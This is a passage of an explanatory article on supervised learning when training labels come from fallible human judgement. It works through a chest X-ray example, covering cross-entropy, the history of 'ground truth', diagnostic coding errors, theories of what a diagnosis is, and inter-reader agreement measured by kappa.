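# Supervised learning and ground truth when the labels are fallible human judgements

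## What does a supervised learner learn from?

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to answer a question from examples that already have answers. The examples might be a bank's records of ten thousand old loans, marked with which borrowers repaid, or a hospital's chest X-rays, each with a doctor's verdict on whether the patient had pneumonia. The program looks for patterns that link the loans or X-rays to the answers, then applies them to new cases. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), most successful uses of machine learning in industry have been supervised learning.

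The recorded answer for an example is its label. The bank's labels come from its own ledgers, and a wrong one is a clerical error. The hospital's labels are conclusions that a trained person drew from an often ambiguous picture. Another trained person might have reached a different conclusion, and either of them might be wrong about the patient. The program handles both kinds of label the same way because of how training works.

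### Pairs, parameters and loss

A dataset for supervised learning is a list of pairs. Each pair contains an input, usually written x, and a label, y. For an X-ray, x is the brightness of every pixel. If the label answers a yes-or-no question, y is 1 ("pneumonia") or 0 ("no pneumonia").

The model is a formula that turns x into a prediction. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a modern image model has millions of them. For a given film and parameter setting, the model returns a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the label is 1. Before training, the parameters are arbitrary, so the estimates are too.

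A second formula, the loss, measures how far each prediction is from its label. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines training as minimising the loss on the examples in the dataset. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. The "supervision" consists only of the labels, so the learner gets no explanation of why a particular film shows pneumonia.

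A low loss on the training pairs proves little, since a model with enough parameters can memorise them and then fail on anything new. Practitioners call this overfitting and guard against it by holding some pairs back. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* (Montagnon, Cerny and colleagues, 2020), a guide for radiologists, gives the common rule of thumb, which is to use 80% of the data for training, 10% for choosing between versions of the model (the validation set), and 10% for a single final measurement (the test set). It adds that all three parts should come from the same data-generating process. In a collection of labelled X-rays, that process includes the person who wrote the labels. That person's habits, good or bad, affect the test set as well as the training set, so a good test result shows that the model can predict this person's labels on new X-rays, which may or may not be what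 the hospital wanted.

### One correction, worked by hand

The standard loss for yes-or-no questions is cross-entropy. For one example it is

loss = −[ y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms survives in any given case. If the label is 1, the loss is −ln(p), which shrinks as p rises towards 1. If the label is 0, the loss is −ln(1 − p), which shrinks as p falls towards 0.

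If the model gives p = 0.7 for a film and the label is 1, the loss is −ln(0.7), about 0.36. Changing the label to 0 raises the loss to −ln(0.3), about 1.20, even though the film, the patient and the model stay the same.

The direction of the correction matters more than the size of the loss. Many models first compute a score z, which can be any number, and convert it into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A probability of 0.7 corresponds to a score of about 0.85. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is p − y, where y is the label. With label 1, the slope is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so raising the score reduces the loss. With label 0, the slope is 0.7 − 0 = +0.7, so lowering the score reduces the loss. Suppose the algorithm moves the score by the size of the slope, in the direction that reduces the loss. With label 1, the score rises to 1.15 and the prediction to 0.76; with label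 0, the score drops to 0.15 and the prediction to 0.54.

So the label alone determines which way the model's prediction moves. If a tired doctor typed 0 for a patient who really had pneumonia, the prediction drops to 0.54, just as it would for a healthy patient with a correct label. A wrong label has a larger effect when the model is confident in the correct answer. If a model gives 0.99 to a true case of pneumonia, its loss is 0.01 if the label is right and 4.61 if it is wrong, and the wrong label produces a correction 99 times as large.

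### What all the corrections add up to

Training repeats this step over the whole dataset, where similar films can have different labels. If ten films look alike to the model, it must give all ten the same p. In this example, six of them carry the label 1 and four the label 0. Each of the six pushes the score up with a force of 1 − p, and each of the four pushes it down with a force of p. The model settles where the forces balance, at 6(1 − p) = 4p, which gives p = 0.6, the share of those films that somebody labelled positive. The average loss is 0.673 at p = 0.6, lower than the 0.693 at p = 0.5, 0.696 at p = 0.7 and 0.984 at p = 0.9.

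This holds in general. Let η be the probability that an input x has the label 1, and let p be the learner's prediction of that probability. A lemma in *Dynamics to decision* (2026) splits the expected cross-entropy at x into two parts. The first is the entropy of η, which measures how mixed the labels are for that kind of input and does not depend on p. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between η and p, which measures the gap between the two distributions and is zero if they match and positive otherwise. The expected loss therefore has a single minimum, at p = η. Squared error has the same minimum, because its expected value is η(1 − η) + (p − η)². Statisticians call losses with this property proper.

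An ideal learner, with unlimited data, a flexible enough formula and a training run that finds the true minimum, thus converges to

P(label = 1 | x),

the probability of the recorded label given the input. Real models fall short of it, because data run out and because any actual model can represent only some functions; *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) deals with that restricted case. But P(label | x) is what they are aimed at.

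That expression differs from the probability that the patient has pneumonia, unless the labels are free of error or the missed cases and false alarms among films of a given kind happen to cancel out. Suppose a faint shadow at the base of the lung means pneumonia half the time, but the doctor who labels the films calls it pneumonia nine times in ten. The ideal output for such a film is 0.9, and a larger dataset labelled by the same doctor brings the model closer to 0.9.

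The procedure cannot tell a wrong label from a right one, since the patient's true state appears in none of these formulas. Software for finding label errors can only flag candidates, which people must then check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran such software over the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio, and human checkers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of all the labels were wrong, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such software looks for labels that clash with the pattern in the other labels, so it misses a mistake that a labeller makes every time.

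Northcutt and colleagues also remark that researchers often assume that test labels are correct if they come from the same distribution as the training labels, and they call this a fallacy. The field's usual name for the labels, "ground truth", encourages this assumption.

### Where the term "ground truth" comes from

The geoscientist Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, searched databases and archives for the origin of "ground truth". As a general phrase for a fundamental truth, it dates back to at least 1833, when it appeared in a poem. Its technical sense comes from remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. The earliest technical uses he found are in Central Intelligence Agency files on aerial reconnaissance from January and February 1964. A footnote in one report defines the phrase as finding out the actual state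 of the terrain beneath the aircraft. In another report, the phrase covers hourly weather reports, flash photographs of the target and airport logs. Woodhouse thinks a military origin is most likely but found no conclusive proof.

The proceedings of NASA's *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session* (1967) show how much labour went into collecting ground truth. Ground parties at a test site in Texas measured crops and soil while the aircraft passed overhead, and kept in touch by radio. To calibrate the airborne heat scanner, they took the temperature of a highway, a reservoir and bare fallow soil immediately before, during and after the flight, then plotted those temperatures against the density of the scanner's film. The image was in doubt, so people checked it against instrument readings taken at the places it showed.

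Even observations made on the ground were fallible, and the people who made them knew it. In *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, Hoffer (1971) told a United Nations meeting that the term "ground truth" had fallen into disfavour, partly because errors in collection had sometimes made it "false data". He preferred "surface observations", but that term did not catch on. In his laboratory's work on water temperature, a two-hour gap between the surface reading and the flight was enough to matter. According to *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), analysts still tend to assume that their ground data are perfect, though they rarely are, and errors in those data can make a map's apparent accuracy very different from its real accuracy.

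The phrase meanwhile moved into computing. Tollmann (2024), in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture*, notes that the Oxford English Dictionary cites a 1977 source that took an original image as the ground truth. By then "ground" had become a metaphor, as she puts it, because the comparison no longer involved the earth's surface. Woodhouse counted about 6,000 remote sensing articles since 1965 with the term in their title, abstract or keywords, and about 22,000 in computer science and engineering.

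In machine learning, "ground truth" now means whatever labels a project treats as correct. Often these are what *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes as expert interpretations made after the fact. In one of its cases, neurologists spent hours painting regions onto brain scans, and the developers then used the painted scans as the true values. The dictionary's remote sensing definition, which Woodhouse quotes, contrasts ground truth with the interpretation of images taken from a distance. A radiologist who labels an X-ray by looking at it is interpreting an image. The reader (the usual word for a clinician whose judgement of a case becomes its label) has the same film as the model and, unless given other information, no other evidence about the lung. By the 1967 standard, such a label is part of what needs to be checked.

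Two cases from Högberg and colleagues show how much the choice of labels can affect what a model learns and how well it scores. A popular practice dataset sorts mushrooms into "edible" and "poisonous" on the authority of a field guide. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones they were, so a model trained on it learns to recognise mushrooms that are either poisonous or of unknown edibility. That category is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but it combines two groups that a toxicologist would need to separate. In the second case, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got an accuracy of 74%. When they regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader types and trained again, they got 92%. Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, observes that ground-truth datasets both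 define what a model has to learn and make it possible to measure how well it has done so. Changing the labels therefore changes both the task and the test.

Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction, even a direct measurement, because someone always chooses the instrument, the place and the categories. That seems right in general, but it leaves out a difference that matters in practice. A badly placed thermometer and a doctor's reading of an ambiguous shadow both involve human choices, but someone can go back and move the thermometer, whereas a second doctor may only add another opinion.

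### Label, target condition and reference standard

Medicine's vocabulary for this is older and more careful than machine learning's, though the two have begun to merge. Montagnon and colleagues list "ground truth" and "gold standard" as synonyms for "reference standard", which they describe as the knowledge that the model is expected to learn. That description covers three separate things.

The target condition is the state of the patient that we want to know about, such as whether they have pneumonia. (Some diagnoses may not name so definite a state.) The reference standard is the best available method of deciding whether the target condition is present. For the liver tumours in Montagnon and colleagues' example, it might be examining tissue under a microscope, a follow-up examination, a different kind of scan or observing the later course of the illness. The label is the 1 or 0 in the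 dataset.

A label can be wrong because even the best available diagnostic method may miss the disease, or because the label came from a quicker method, such as one reader's glance at the X-ray or a program that scans old written reports for the word "pneumonia". Either of these quicker methods can supply a project's ground truth, and the training algorithm will treat the resulting labels just as it would treat biopsy results.

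### A running example: 1,000 chest X-rays

In an invented example, 1,000 patients each have one chest X-ray, and 100 of them have pneumonia. The prevalence of pneumonia, meaning the share of patients who have it, is therefore 10%. A real hospital has no perfect list of who has pneumonia, but the example assumes one so that we can count the mistakes.

One reader labels all the films. Her sensitivity, the share of patients with pneumonia whom she labels positive, is 80%. Her specificity, the share of patients without pneumonia whom she labels negative, is 90%. These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of actual radiologists' performance.

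| | Has pneumonia | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "pneumonia" | 80 true positives | 90 false alarms | 170 |
| Labelled "no pneumonia" | 20 misses | 810 true negatives | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

She gets 890 of the 1,000 labels right, or 89%. But only 80 of her 170 positive labels (47%) belong to patients who have pneumonia. Her negative labels are much more reliable, with 810 of 830 (nearly 98%) correct.

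The figure for positive labels is low because the prevalence is low. Only one patient in ten is sick, so the reader's false alarms among the healthy (10% of 900, or 90) outnumber her true positives among the sick (80% of 100, or 80). If 500 of the 1,000 films showed pneumonia and her sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, she would produce 400 true positives and 50 false alarms, and 89% of her positive labels would be right.

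The overall accuracy of 89% is a poor guide for a related reason. Marking every film "no pneumonia" would be right 900 times in 1,000, one percentage point better than her result, but it would find none of the sick patients. Its sensitivity would be zero and its specificity 100%, which is why medical studies report the two separately.

If a developer trains a model on her work with the usual split, 800 films go into training. If the split preserves the proportions, 136 of them carry a positive label, 64 rightly and 72 wrongly. The model receives the films and the labels, but not the columns of the table. If it could extract nothing from the pixels and had to give every film the same number, the loss would be lowest at 0.17, the frequency of the positive label, although only 10% of the patients are ill. A model that called all 1,000 patients correctly would disagree with 110 of the labels,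 and each disagreement would increase its loss.

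## Is a diagnosis an objectively measurable fact?

The running example assumes a perfect list of the 100 patients who have pneumonia. For some diagnoses, better evidence could in principle produce such a list. For others, two doctors who knew everything about a patient's body could still disagree, because they draw the boundary of the disease in different places. Datasets record both kinds of diagnosis as a 1 or a 0, so we have to find out how a label was assigned to know what it means.

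### From the patient's lungs to the label

One of the 100 is a 70-year-old man with bacteria multiplying in the air sacs of his right lung. The infection exists before anyone examines him. It gives him a cough and a fever, and the fluid in his lung appears on an X-ray as a white patch, which radiologists call consolidation. But other illnesses also cause all three, and some patients with pneumonia have no fever.

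*Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) sets out the steps by which a hospital patient in the United States acquires a diagnostic code, and what can go wrong at each. When patient and doctor first talk, the patient may mention only some of his symptoms, or the doctor may fail to ask about the rest. The doctor may then order the wrong test, lack access to the right one, or misread the result.

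The doctor has to infer the illness from this evidence, and two doctors may not have the same evidence. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 chest X-ray studies. One set was the majority vote of five radiologists who looked at each image without the patient's history. The other came from a single radiologist who read only the summary of the original written report. In 49 studies, the report label was positive for oedema (fluid in the lungs) and the image label was negative. One of those reports described the oedema as "decreased", because its writer knew from earlier information that the fluid was clearing. The five radiologists had only the one film, so the report's writer may well have been right and the majority wrong.

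Radiologists also leave out things they have seen. Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, had one group of radiologists label 1,000 chest X-ray studies from the images and another group label them from the reports. The first group found an enlarged heart in 121 studies and the second in 37, and they agreed on only about 13. Two experts reviewed a selection of the disagreements and found that, in most of them, the reporting radiologist had written down only what mattered for the question at hand, leaving out things like catheters, unchanged findings and the worn spines of elderly patients. This is sensible on a busy ward, but it makes the report a poor record of what the image shows.

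Jain and colleagues found the same habit in intensive care, where doctors X-ray a patient repeatedly and radiologists often do not mention an enlarged heart again unless it changes. In 101 of their 500 studies, the image label was positive for an enlarged heart and the report label was negative. The labelling instructions also had an effect, because the radiologist who labelled the reports had to mark only the most specific condition and leave broader categories blank. Jain and colleagues suspect that this rule caused their largest disagreement, 223 studies with conflicting labels for a widened outline of the heart and central chest.

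When the man with pneumonia goes home, a coder turns his written diagnosis into a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list that hospitals use for statistics and billing. One doctor may describe a stroke as an "intracerebral hemorrhage" and another may call the same stroke a "cerebrovascular accident". O'Malley and colleagues point out that both terms are technically correct but lead to different codes. The coder must also pick a principal diagnosis, the condition chiefly responsible for the admission, and has three candidates if the pneumonia has led to respiratory failure and to sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

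Money can influence which diagnosis code is chosen. Since October 1983, Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, has paid hospitals according to groups of diagnosis codes. O'Malley and colleagues list "upcoding", choosing a code that pays more than the record justifies, among coders' errors. *Diagnostic Coding Intensity among a Pneumonia Inpatient Cohort* explains that a hospital often receives a higher payment if it records more secondary diagnoses, although excess coding counts as fraud even if it is unintentional.

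Codes can therefore change while patients stay much the same. *Pneumonia hospitalisations in Scotland following the introduction of pneumococcal conjugate vaccination* cites American figures showing that, from 2003 to 2009, pneumonia became less common as a principal diagnosis while sepsis and respiratory failure became more common. Part of the apparent fall in pneumonia may have been a change in coding. *Trends in Hospital Costs and Levels of Services Provided for Children* gives a clearer example. Among children with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways, the share with bronchiolitis as their principal diagnosis fell from 45.7% to 33.9% between 2010 and 2019, while the share with respiratory failure rose from 0.7% to 11.4%. The proportion in all other payment groups stayed level, which suggests that hospitals replaced one diagnosis with the other. The codes alone cannot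 rule out the possibility that the children were also sicker in 2019.

Many doubtful diagnostic codes have no motive behind them. In Tasmania's four public emergency departments, clinicians enter the codes themselves and can code patients they have never treated. Tran, Tham and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, had two reviewers check the codes for 300 visits. The reviewers gave identical ratings for 208 visits, judging 139 codes correct and only 9 clearly incorrect. Many of the other codes were too general to be useful for research, or the notes had too little detail to check them. Tran and colleagues report an accuracy of 66.8% (139 of 208), which excludes the 92 visits on which the reviewers differed. Those visits were presumably harder to code. Across all 300 visits, both reviewers judged the code correct in only 46%.

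The last step is to extract a label from each report. A developer with hundreds of thousands of reports will usually use a program for this, and the program can make mistakes. Olatunji and colleagues tested one on their 1,000 reports. It labelled 240 of them as showing an enlarged heart, while radiologists reading the same text found only 37. The developer also has to decide how to label "possible pneumonia" and reports that do not mention pneumonia. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) describes a common rule, which counts uncertain findings as not positive, as one of several possible rules. Jain and colleagues counted a finding as negative if the report did not mention it, so if the radiologist did not mention the white patch in the man's lung, his label would be 0.

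His label can also be wrong even if nobody makes a mistake. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* (Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes erroneous data, which misstate what somebody set out to record, from imprecise data, which are accurate but do not quite capture what is of interest. A coder who enters sepsis as the man's principal diagnosis may have followed every rule, but a developer who uses principal diagnoses as pneumonia labels will still give him a 0.

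### Four kinds of diagnosis

Even if every step from the bedside to the dataset went perfectly, different diagnoses would state different sorts of fact.

A broken bone is the simplest case. A crack in the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, may be invisible on the first X-ray and plain on another two weeks later. A doctor who wrote "no fracture" on the first day was wrong, even if the conclusion was reasonable at the time. The same is true of hernias. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Research Suggests Use of Billing Codes to Find Diagnoses* describes a study in which researchers had images for 28,600 patients with a billing code for hernia. The images showed a hernia in only 36% of them. A scan can miss a hernia that has slipped back into place, so some of the other codes may have been right, but each patient either had a hernia or did not. The running example treats pneumonia the same way.

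One common test for diabetes measures HbA1c, the share of a patient's haemoglobin that has glucose attached to it, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. A patient at 6.5% or above counts as diabetic. An international expert committee recommended that threshold in 2009, largely because a form of eye damage becomes more common at around that level. A patient at 6.4% and a patient at 6.6% are in almost the same condition, and a second blood sample could put either of them on the other side of the threshold. Repeated tests can establish a patient's HbA1c but not where the threshold should be, because somebody has to decide how much extra risk amounts to a disease.

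A threshold is harder to apply when people have to measure by eye. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells, which make antibodies. The World Health Organization's criteria include at least 10% clonal plasma cells (those descended from a single cell) in the bone marrow. Suppose one haematologist counts 52 plasma cells among 500 cells, or 10.4%, and a colleague classifies four of the 52 as something else. The colleague's total is 48, or 9.6%, and by that count the patient doesn't meet the criterion.

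Sepsis and major depression are syndromes, clusters of signs or symptoms that tend to occur together, and committees decide what belongs in each cluster. A consensus conference in 1991 defined sepsis as infection plus at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a pulse above 90, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. In 2016 an international task force redefined it as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection, which doctors identify by a rise of two or more points on a scale of organ failure. Suppose the man with pneumonia has a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 100, but his organ failure score has not risen. He has sepsis under the definition that most hospitals used in 2015, but not under the 2016 definition.

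Hospital statistics on sepsis depend on how cases are defined and coded. *Use of explicit ICD9-CM codes to identify adult severe sepsis* reports an incidence of severe sepsis of 97.5 cases per 100,000 inhabitants when two sets of codes are counted, and 60.6 when only the codes that explicitly name severe sepsis or septic shock are counted. Cases with those explicit codes rose from 13,156 in 2006 to 30,026 in 2011. In *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding*, Thomas, Jafarzadeh and colleagues (2015) ask whether such increases in insurance data come from more illness, better detection or new documentation habits. In machine learning, a change of definition is a form of concept drift, which *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) describes as a change in the relationship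 between the inputs and the label. A hospital that pools its records from 2015 and 2017 may be training a model on labels that follow two different definitions of sepsis.

There is no blood test or scan for major depression. The American Psychiatric Association's manual requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, and at least one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. 227 combinations of symptoms qualify, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. The association also decides which conditions count as disorders. In 1973 it voted to remove homosexuality from the manual, which changed the correct label for some people without any change in their state of mind.

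Some categories depend on trained perception. In *Seeing the random forest through the decision trees*, Gonzalez, Saha and colleagues (2023) explain that pathologists diagnose tissue by comparing what they see under the microscope with written criteria. Other pathologists wrote those criteria and included only features they expected their colleagues to recognise. Trainees learn what the words refer to by looking at many cases with a supervisor. This works well for typical cells. But plasma cells, according to Gitau, range continuously from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced haematologists classify the borderline ones differently. When two of them disagree, one may have overlooked a detail, or both may have seen everything there is to see and apply the term "plasma cell" a little more or less widely.

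### Facts that nobody has measured

O'Malley and colleagues state the realist position clearly. They treat a patient's true disease as one variable and the assigned code as another, and they count anything that makes the code differ from the disease as error. Error is random if it follows no pattern and systematic if it recurs on a recognisable kind of case.

An obvious difficulty is that nobody ever observes the true variable. O'Malley and colleagues themselves remark that hardly any diagnosis is certain, even one made at autopsy. But it does not follow that there is nothing to be right or wrong about, as their own example of the transient ischaemic attack shows. In such an attack, the blood supply to part of the brain fails briefly and the symptoms disappear within 24 hours. When they wrote, no blood test or scan could confirm that one had happened, and doctors often disagreed. Yet if a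 woman felt her arm go numb on Tuesday afternoon, either blood had stopped reaching part of her brain or it had not. The lack of a test limited what her doctors could know about that afternoon, but it had no effect on what had happened in her head. (The 24-hour limit is a different matter. Doctors chose it, and could have chosen another.)

Gonzalez and colleagues illustrate the same gap between evidence and fact with a story from one of them, who trained in forensic pathology in Bogotá. Bodies often arrived there without any witness account of the death. After each dissection his professor would ask, "how are you gonna kill it?", meaning what cause of death he would write down. The joke works because the person had already died of something, whatever the trainee wrote.

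Realism is harder to defend if the name of the disease does not refer to anything definite. The target condition can be written as D(s), the result of applying a definition of the disease, D, to the patient's state, s. Two doctors who disagree may have different beliefs about s, in which case at least one of them is mistaken. They may also agree about s but use different versions of D, and then each can be right by their own definition. If D is vague, as it is for a borderline cell, D(s) may have no answer for some states.

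Changing the definition of a disease can change a reader's measured accuracy even when her labels stay the same. In the running example, suppose that the hospital widens its definition of pneumonia to include 20 more patients with faint shadows and mild symptoms, 10 of whom the reader had labelled positive. She has now found 90 of 120 patients with pneumonia, so her sensitivity drops from 80% to 75%. Her false alarms fall from 90 among 900 patients without pneumonia to 80 among 880, so her specificity rises from 90% to 91%. Something similar happens in real records. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* cites a review in which hospital codes picked up between 36% and 94% of heart attacks, depending partly on whether "possible" heart attacks were counted as well as "definite" ones.

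### Is every ground truth a construction?

Högberg and colleagues hold that people construct every ground truth, so they would be wary of the phrase "true disease". One of their examples is a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars. Its makers counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image of the site without the crater and a later image with it. A crater that formed shortly before the first image of its site would therefore not count as fresh. Other source images, or another definition of "fresh", would have produced a different ground truth for the same planet.

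Medical instruments involve comparable choices. A heart looks larger on a chest X-ray taken from the front with a portable machine than on a standard one taken from behind. The HbA1c test for diabetes reads low in people whose red blood cells die early, because their haemoglobin has had less time to collect glucose. The usual alternative, a fasting blood sugar test, identifies a somewhat different group of people as diabetic. Anyone who wants to treat a reading as the truth about a patient has to know which instrument produced it and how it was used.

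But the craters also show the limits of this argument. Högberg and colleagues write that the catalogue probably labels some "genuinely fresh" impacts as not fresh, which only makes sense if a crater has a real age that the catalogue can get wrong. The choice of images limited what the cataloguers could know, and the choice of definition settled what "fresh" meant, but neither affected when the rock hit. Similarly, moving the machine doesn't change the size of the patient's heart.

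Högberg and colleagues raise and answer four objections to their argument. The first is that the datasets in use are the best representations of natural facts. They reply that other choices would have led to a different ground truth. That is true, but it does not make those choices equally good. For a sore wrist, labels from a scan taken two weeks later are better than labels from the first X-ray, because they match the state of the bone more often.

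They next argue that an expert is neither an oracle, who is always right, nor a neutral sensor, who merely registers what is there, citing evidence that medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier assessments. This is a good argument that experts are fallible, but a weaker argument that diagnoses are not facts, since two radiologists who disagree about whether a bone is broken cannot both be right.

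They reply to the suggestion that more data, or more kinds of data, would solve the problem by saying that nothing can remove the element of choice. This is convincing for diabetes, sepsis and depression. A committee can study eye damage in a million patients and will still have to choose a threshold. It is less convincing for fractures, where more data would solve most of the problem. The last objection is that documenting all these choices takes too much work. They answer that people need this documentation to use the labels properly. One can accept that answer without sharing their philosophy, and can also accept their proposal to build several ground truths for one problem and compare the results. For example, a hospital could score its sepsis model against both the 1991 and the 2016 definitions.

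### Agreement with a profession

Gitau argues that a diagnosis is a judgement within a professional tradition, and that it is correct when it coheres with that tradition's standard. The argument draws on Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician who proposed in 1935 that scientific facts arise within "thought collectives", communities that share training, instruments and unwritten standards. Fleck's main example was syphilis, which doctors had understood at different times as a punishment for lust, an illness that mercury relieved, and the condition that a particular blood test detected. Gitau writes that when two haematologists disagree about a borderline cell, "neither is simply wrong", because they apply slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down and that is open to interpretation and revision.

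This account fits borderline cells better than the realist account does, but it has a problem as a general theory of correctness. Gitau warns that 94% accuracy on a test set does not mean that a model's outputs match clinical reality 94% of the time. The warning is sound, and it requires that clinical reality can differ from the professional standard. If the standard alone determined what was correct, a model that agreed with it 94% of the time would be right 94% of the time.

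This view also does not easily explain why professions revise their standards. Pathologists can often identify an ambiguous cell with a stain that binds to proteins on plasma cells. Gonzalez and colleagues report that staining and molecular techniques, which began as aids to microscopy, are now redefining some classifications that pathologists once based on appearance. A follower of Fleck could answer that pathologists revise a category when it clashes with other things they accept, such as figures on survival or response to treatment. But whether a patient survives does not depend on what pathologists agree about.

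Gonzalez and colleagues defend a more modest version on practical grounds. They argue that as long as treatment depends on categories that pathologists define by what they can see, no source of labels for those categories is likely to be more reliable than a pathologist. They don't take a side in the old dispute between naturalists, who think that biology alone can determine what is a disease, and normativists, who think that the word "disease" always involves a value judgement. They also call the classifications "moving targets" because they usually change over time, and think it may be impossible to predict how they will change.

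### Is the label a valid measure?

Psychologists met the same problem with qualities such as intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a quality a construct. They proposed judging a test by whether its results fit a network of predictions about how the construct relates to other things. A good anxiety test, for instance, should give higher scores to people about to have an operation. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this approach to computer systems. They separated the construct from its operationalisation, the recorded quantity that stands in for it, and described several ways to check whether that quantity measures the construct.

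Jacobs and Wallach's checks are easy to apply to a billing code for pneumonia. If the code is valid, patients given it should show consolidation on their X-rays much more often than other patients (convergent validity). The code should appear less often in people who are breathless from heart failure than in people with pneumonia (discriminant validity). It should also help predict outcomes that pneumonia affects, such as who gets better on antibiotics (predictive validity). Jacobs and Wallach also ask what happens once people start to rely on the measure (consequential validity). For example, if a code for bronchiolitis starts to affect a hospital's income, it might track the illness less accurately than it did before.

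This approach lets a developer test a label without deciding what a disease is, and it can expose a bad label even if nobody knows any individual patient's true state. If a hospital found its pneumonia code as often in patients with clear lungs as in patients with consolidation, it would have good reason to distrust the code. Passing these tests proves less than failing them, because a diagnosis of depression might predict fairly well who will need time off work even if the 227 combinations of symptoms have a dozen different causes. The label would then be useful, and a model could learn to reproduce it, even though the patients had no single state in common.

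## How often do clinicians disagree, and how often are they wrong?

We know much more about how often clinicians agree than about how often they are right. Researchers can measure agreement by having two clinicians judge the same cases, but to measure error they also need better evidence than a clinician's judgement, such as an autopsy, which most patients never have. Many studies report agreement as a statistic called kappa, which is easy to mistake for a measure of accuracy.

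### Two readers and 1,000 films

Suppose a second reader labels the 1,000 X-rays in the running example, with the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (90%) as the first. Suppose too that the two readers make mistakes independently, both among patients who have pneumonia and among those who don't. Within each group, a mistake by one reader then makes a mistake by the other no more likely.

Both readers then find the pneumonia in 64 of the 100 sick patients (80% of 80%), both miss it in 4, and they disagree on 32. Among the 900 patients without pneumonia, both wrongly report it in 9 cases, both correctly report "no pneumonia" in 729, and they disagree on 162.

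| | Second reader: "pneumonia" | Second reader: "no pneumonia" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: "pneumonia" | 73 | 97 | 170 |
| First reader: "no pneumonia" | 97 | 733 | 830 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

They agree on 806 films, or 80.6%. But they would agree on most films even if neither of them looked. Two people who each wrote "pneumonia" on a random 17% of the films would both write it 2.9% of the time (0.17 × 0.17) and both write "no pneumonia" 68.9% of the time (0.83 × 0.83), so they would agree on 71.8% by luck. *Histopathological grading of breast ductal carcinoma In Situ* reserves the word "reproducibility" for the agreement that chance cannot explain. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of it for two readers, is

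kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which here gives (0.806 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) = 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two readers have a kappa of 0.31 although each of them is right 89% of the time.

Kappa also depends on how common the disease is. If 500 of the 1,000 patients had pneumonia and the readers kept the same sensitivity and specificity, each would be right 85% of the time and they would agree on 75% of the films. Both figures are lower than before, but kappa rises to 0.49 because the agreement expected by chance falls to 50.5%. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (Liu, Rajamanickam and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "kappa paradox" and does not use kappa because few of the study's patients had the disease.

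A 2025 study of breast cancer surgery, *Towards a New Standard*, shows the same effect. Two pathologists assessed tissue images in 146 paired evaluations. They agreed on whether a tumour was present 97.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.942. They agreed on whether the specimen was suitable for assessment 98.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.651, presumably because nearly all the specimens were suitable.

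If the first reader had instead trained the second and passed on all her habits, he would miss the same 20 cases of pneumonia and raise the same 90 false alarms. The two would agree on every film, giving a kappa of 1, but each would still be right only 89% of the time. Real readers fall somewhere between these extremes, since they share textbooks and teachers but not every habit. The review *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (2026) cites work in which annotators' systematic preferences distorted measures of agreement.

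The rate at which two readers disagree sets a lower limit on their error rate. If a yes-or-no question has a true answer, exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate must be at least half their rate of disagreement. The independent readers disagreed on 194 films, so their average error rate must be at least 9.7%. It is 11%, because both were also wrong on 13 other films, which adds 26 mistakes for a total of 220. But disagreement sets no upper limit on error, since the trained pair never disagree and make just as many mistakes.

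### Breast biopsies

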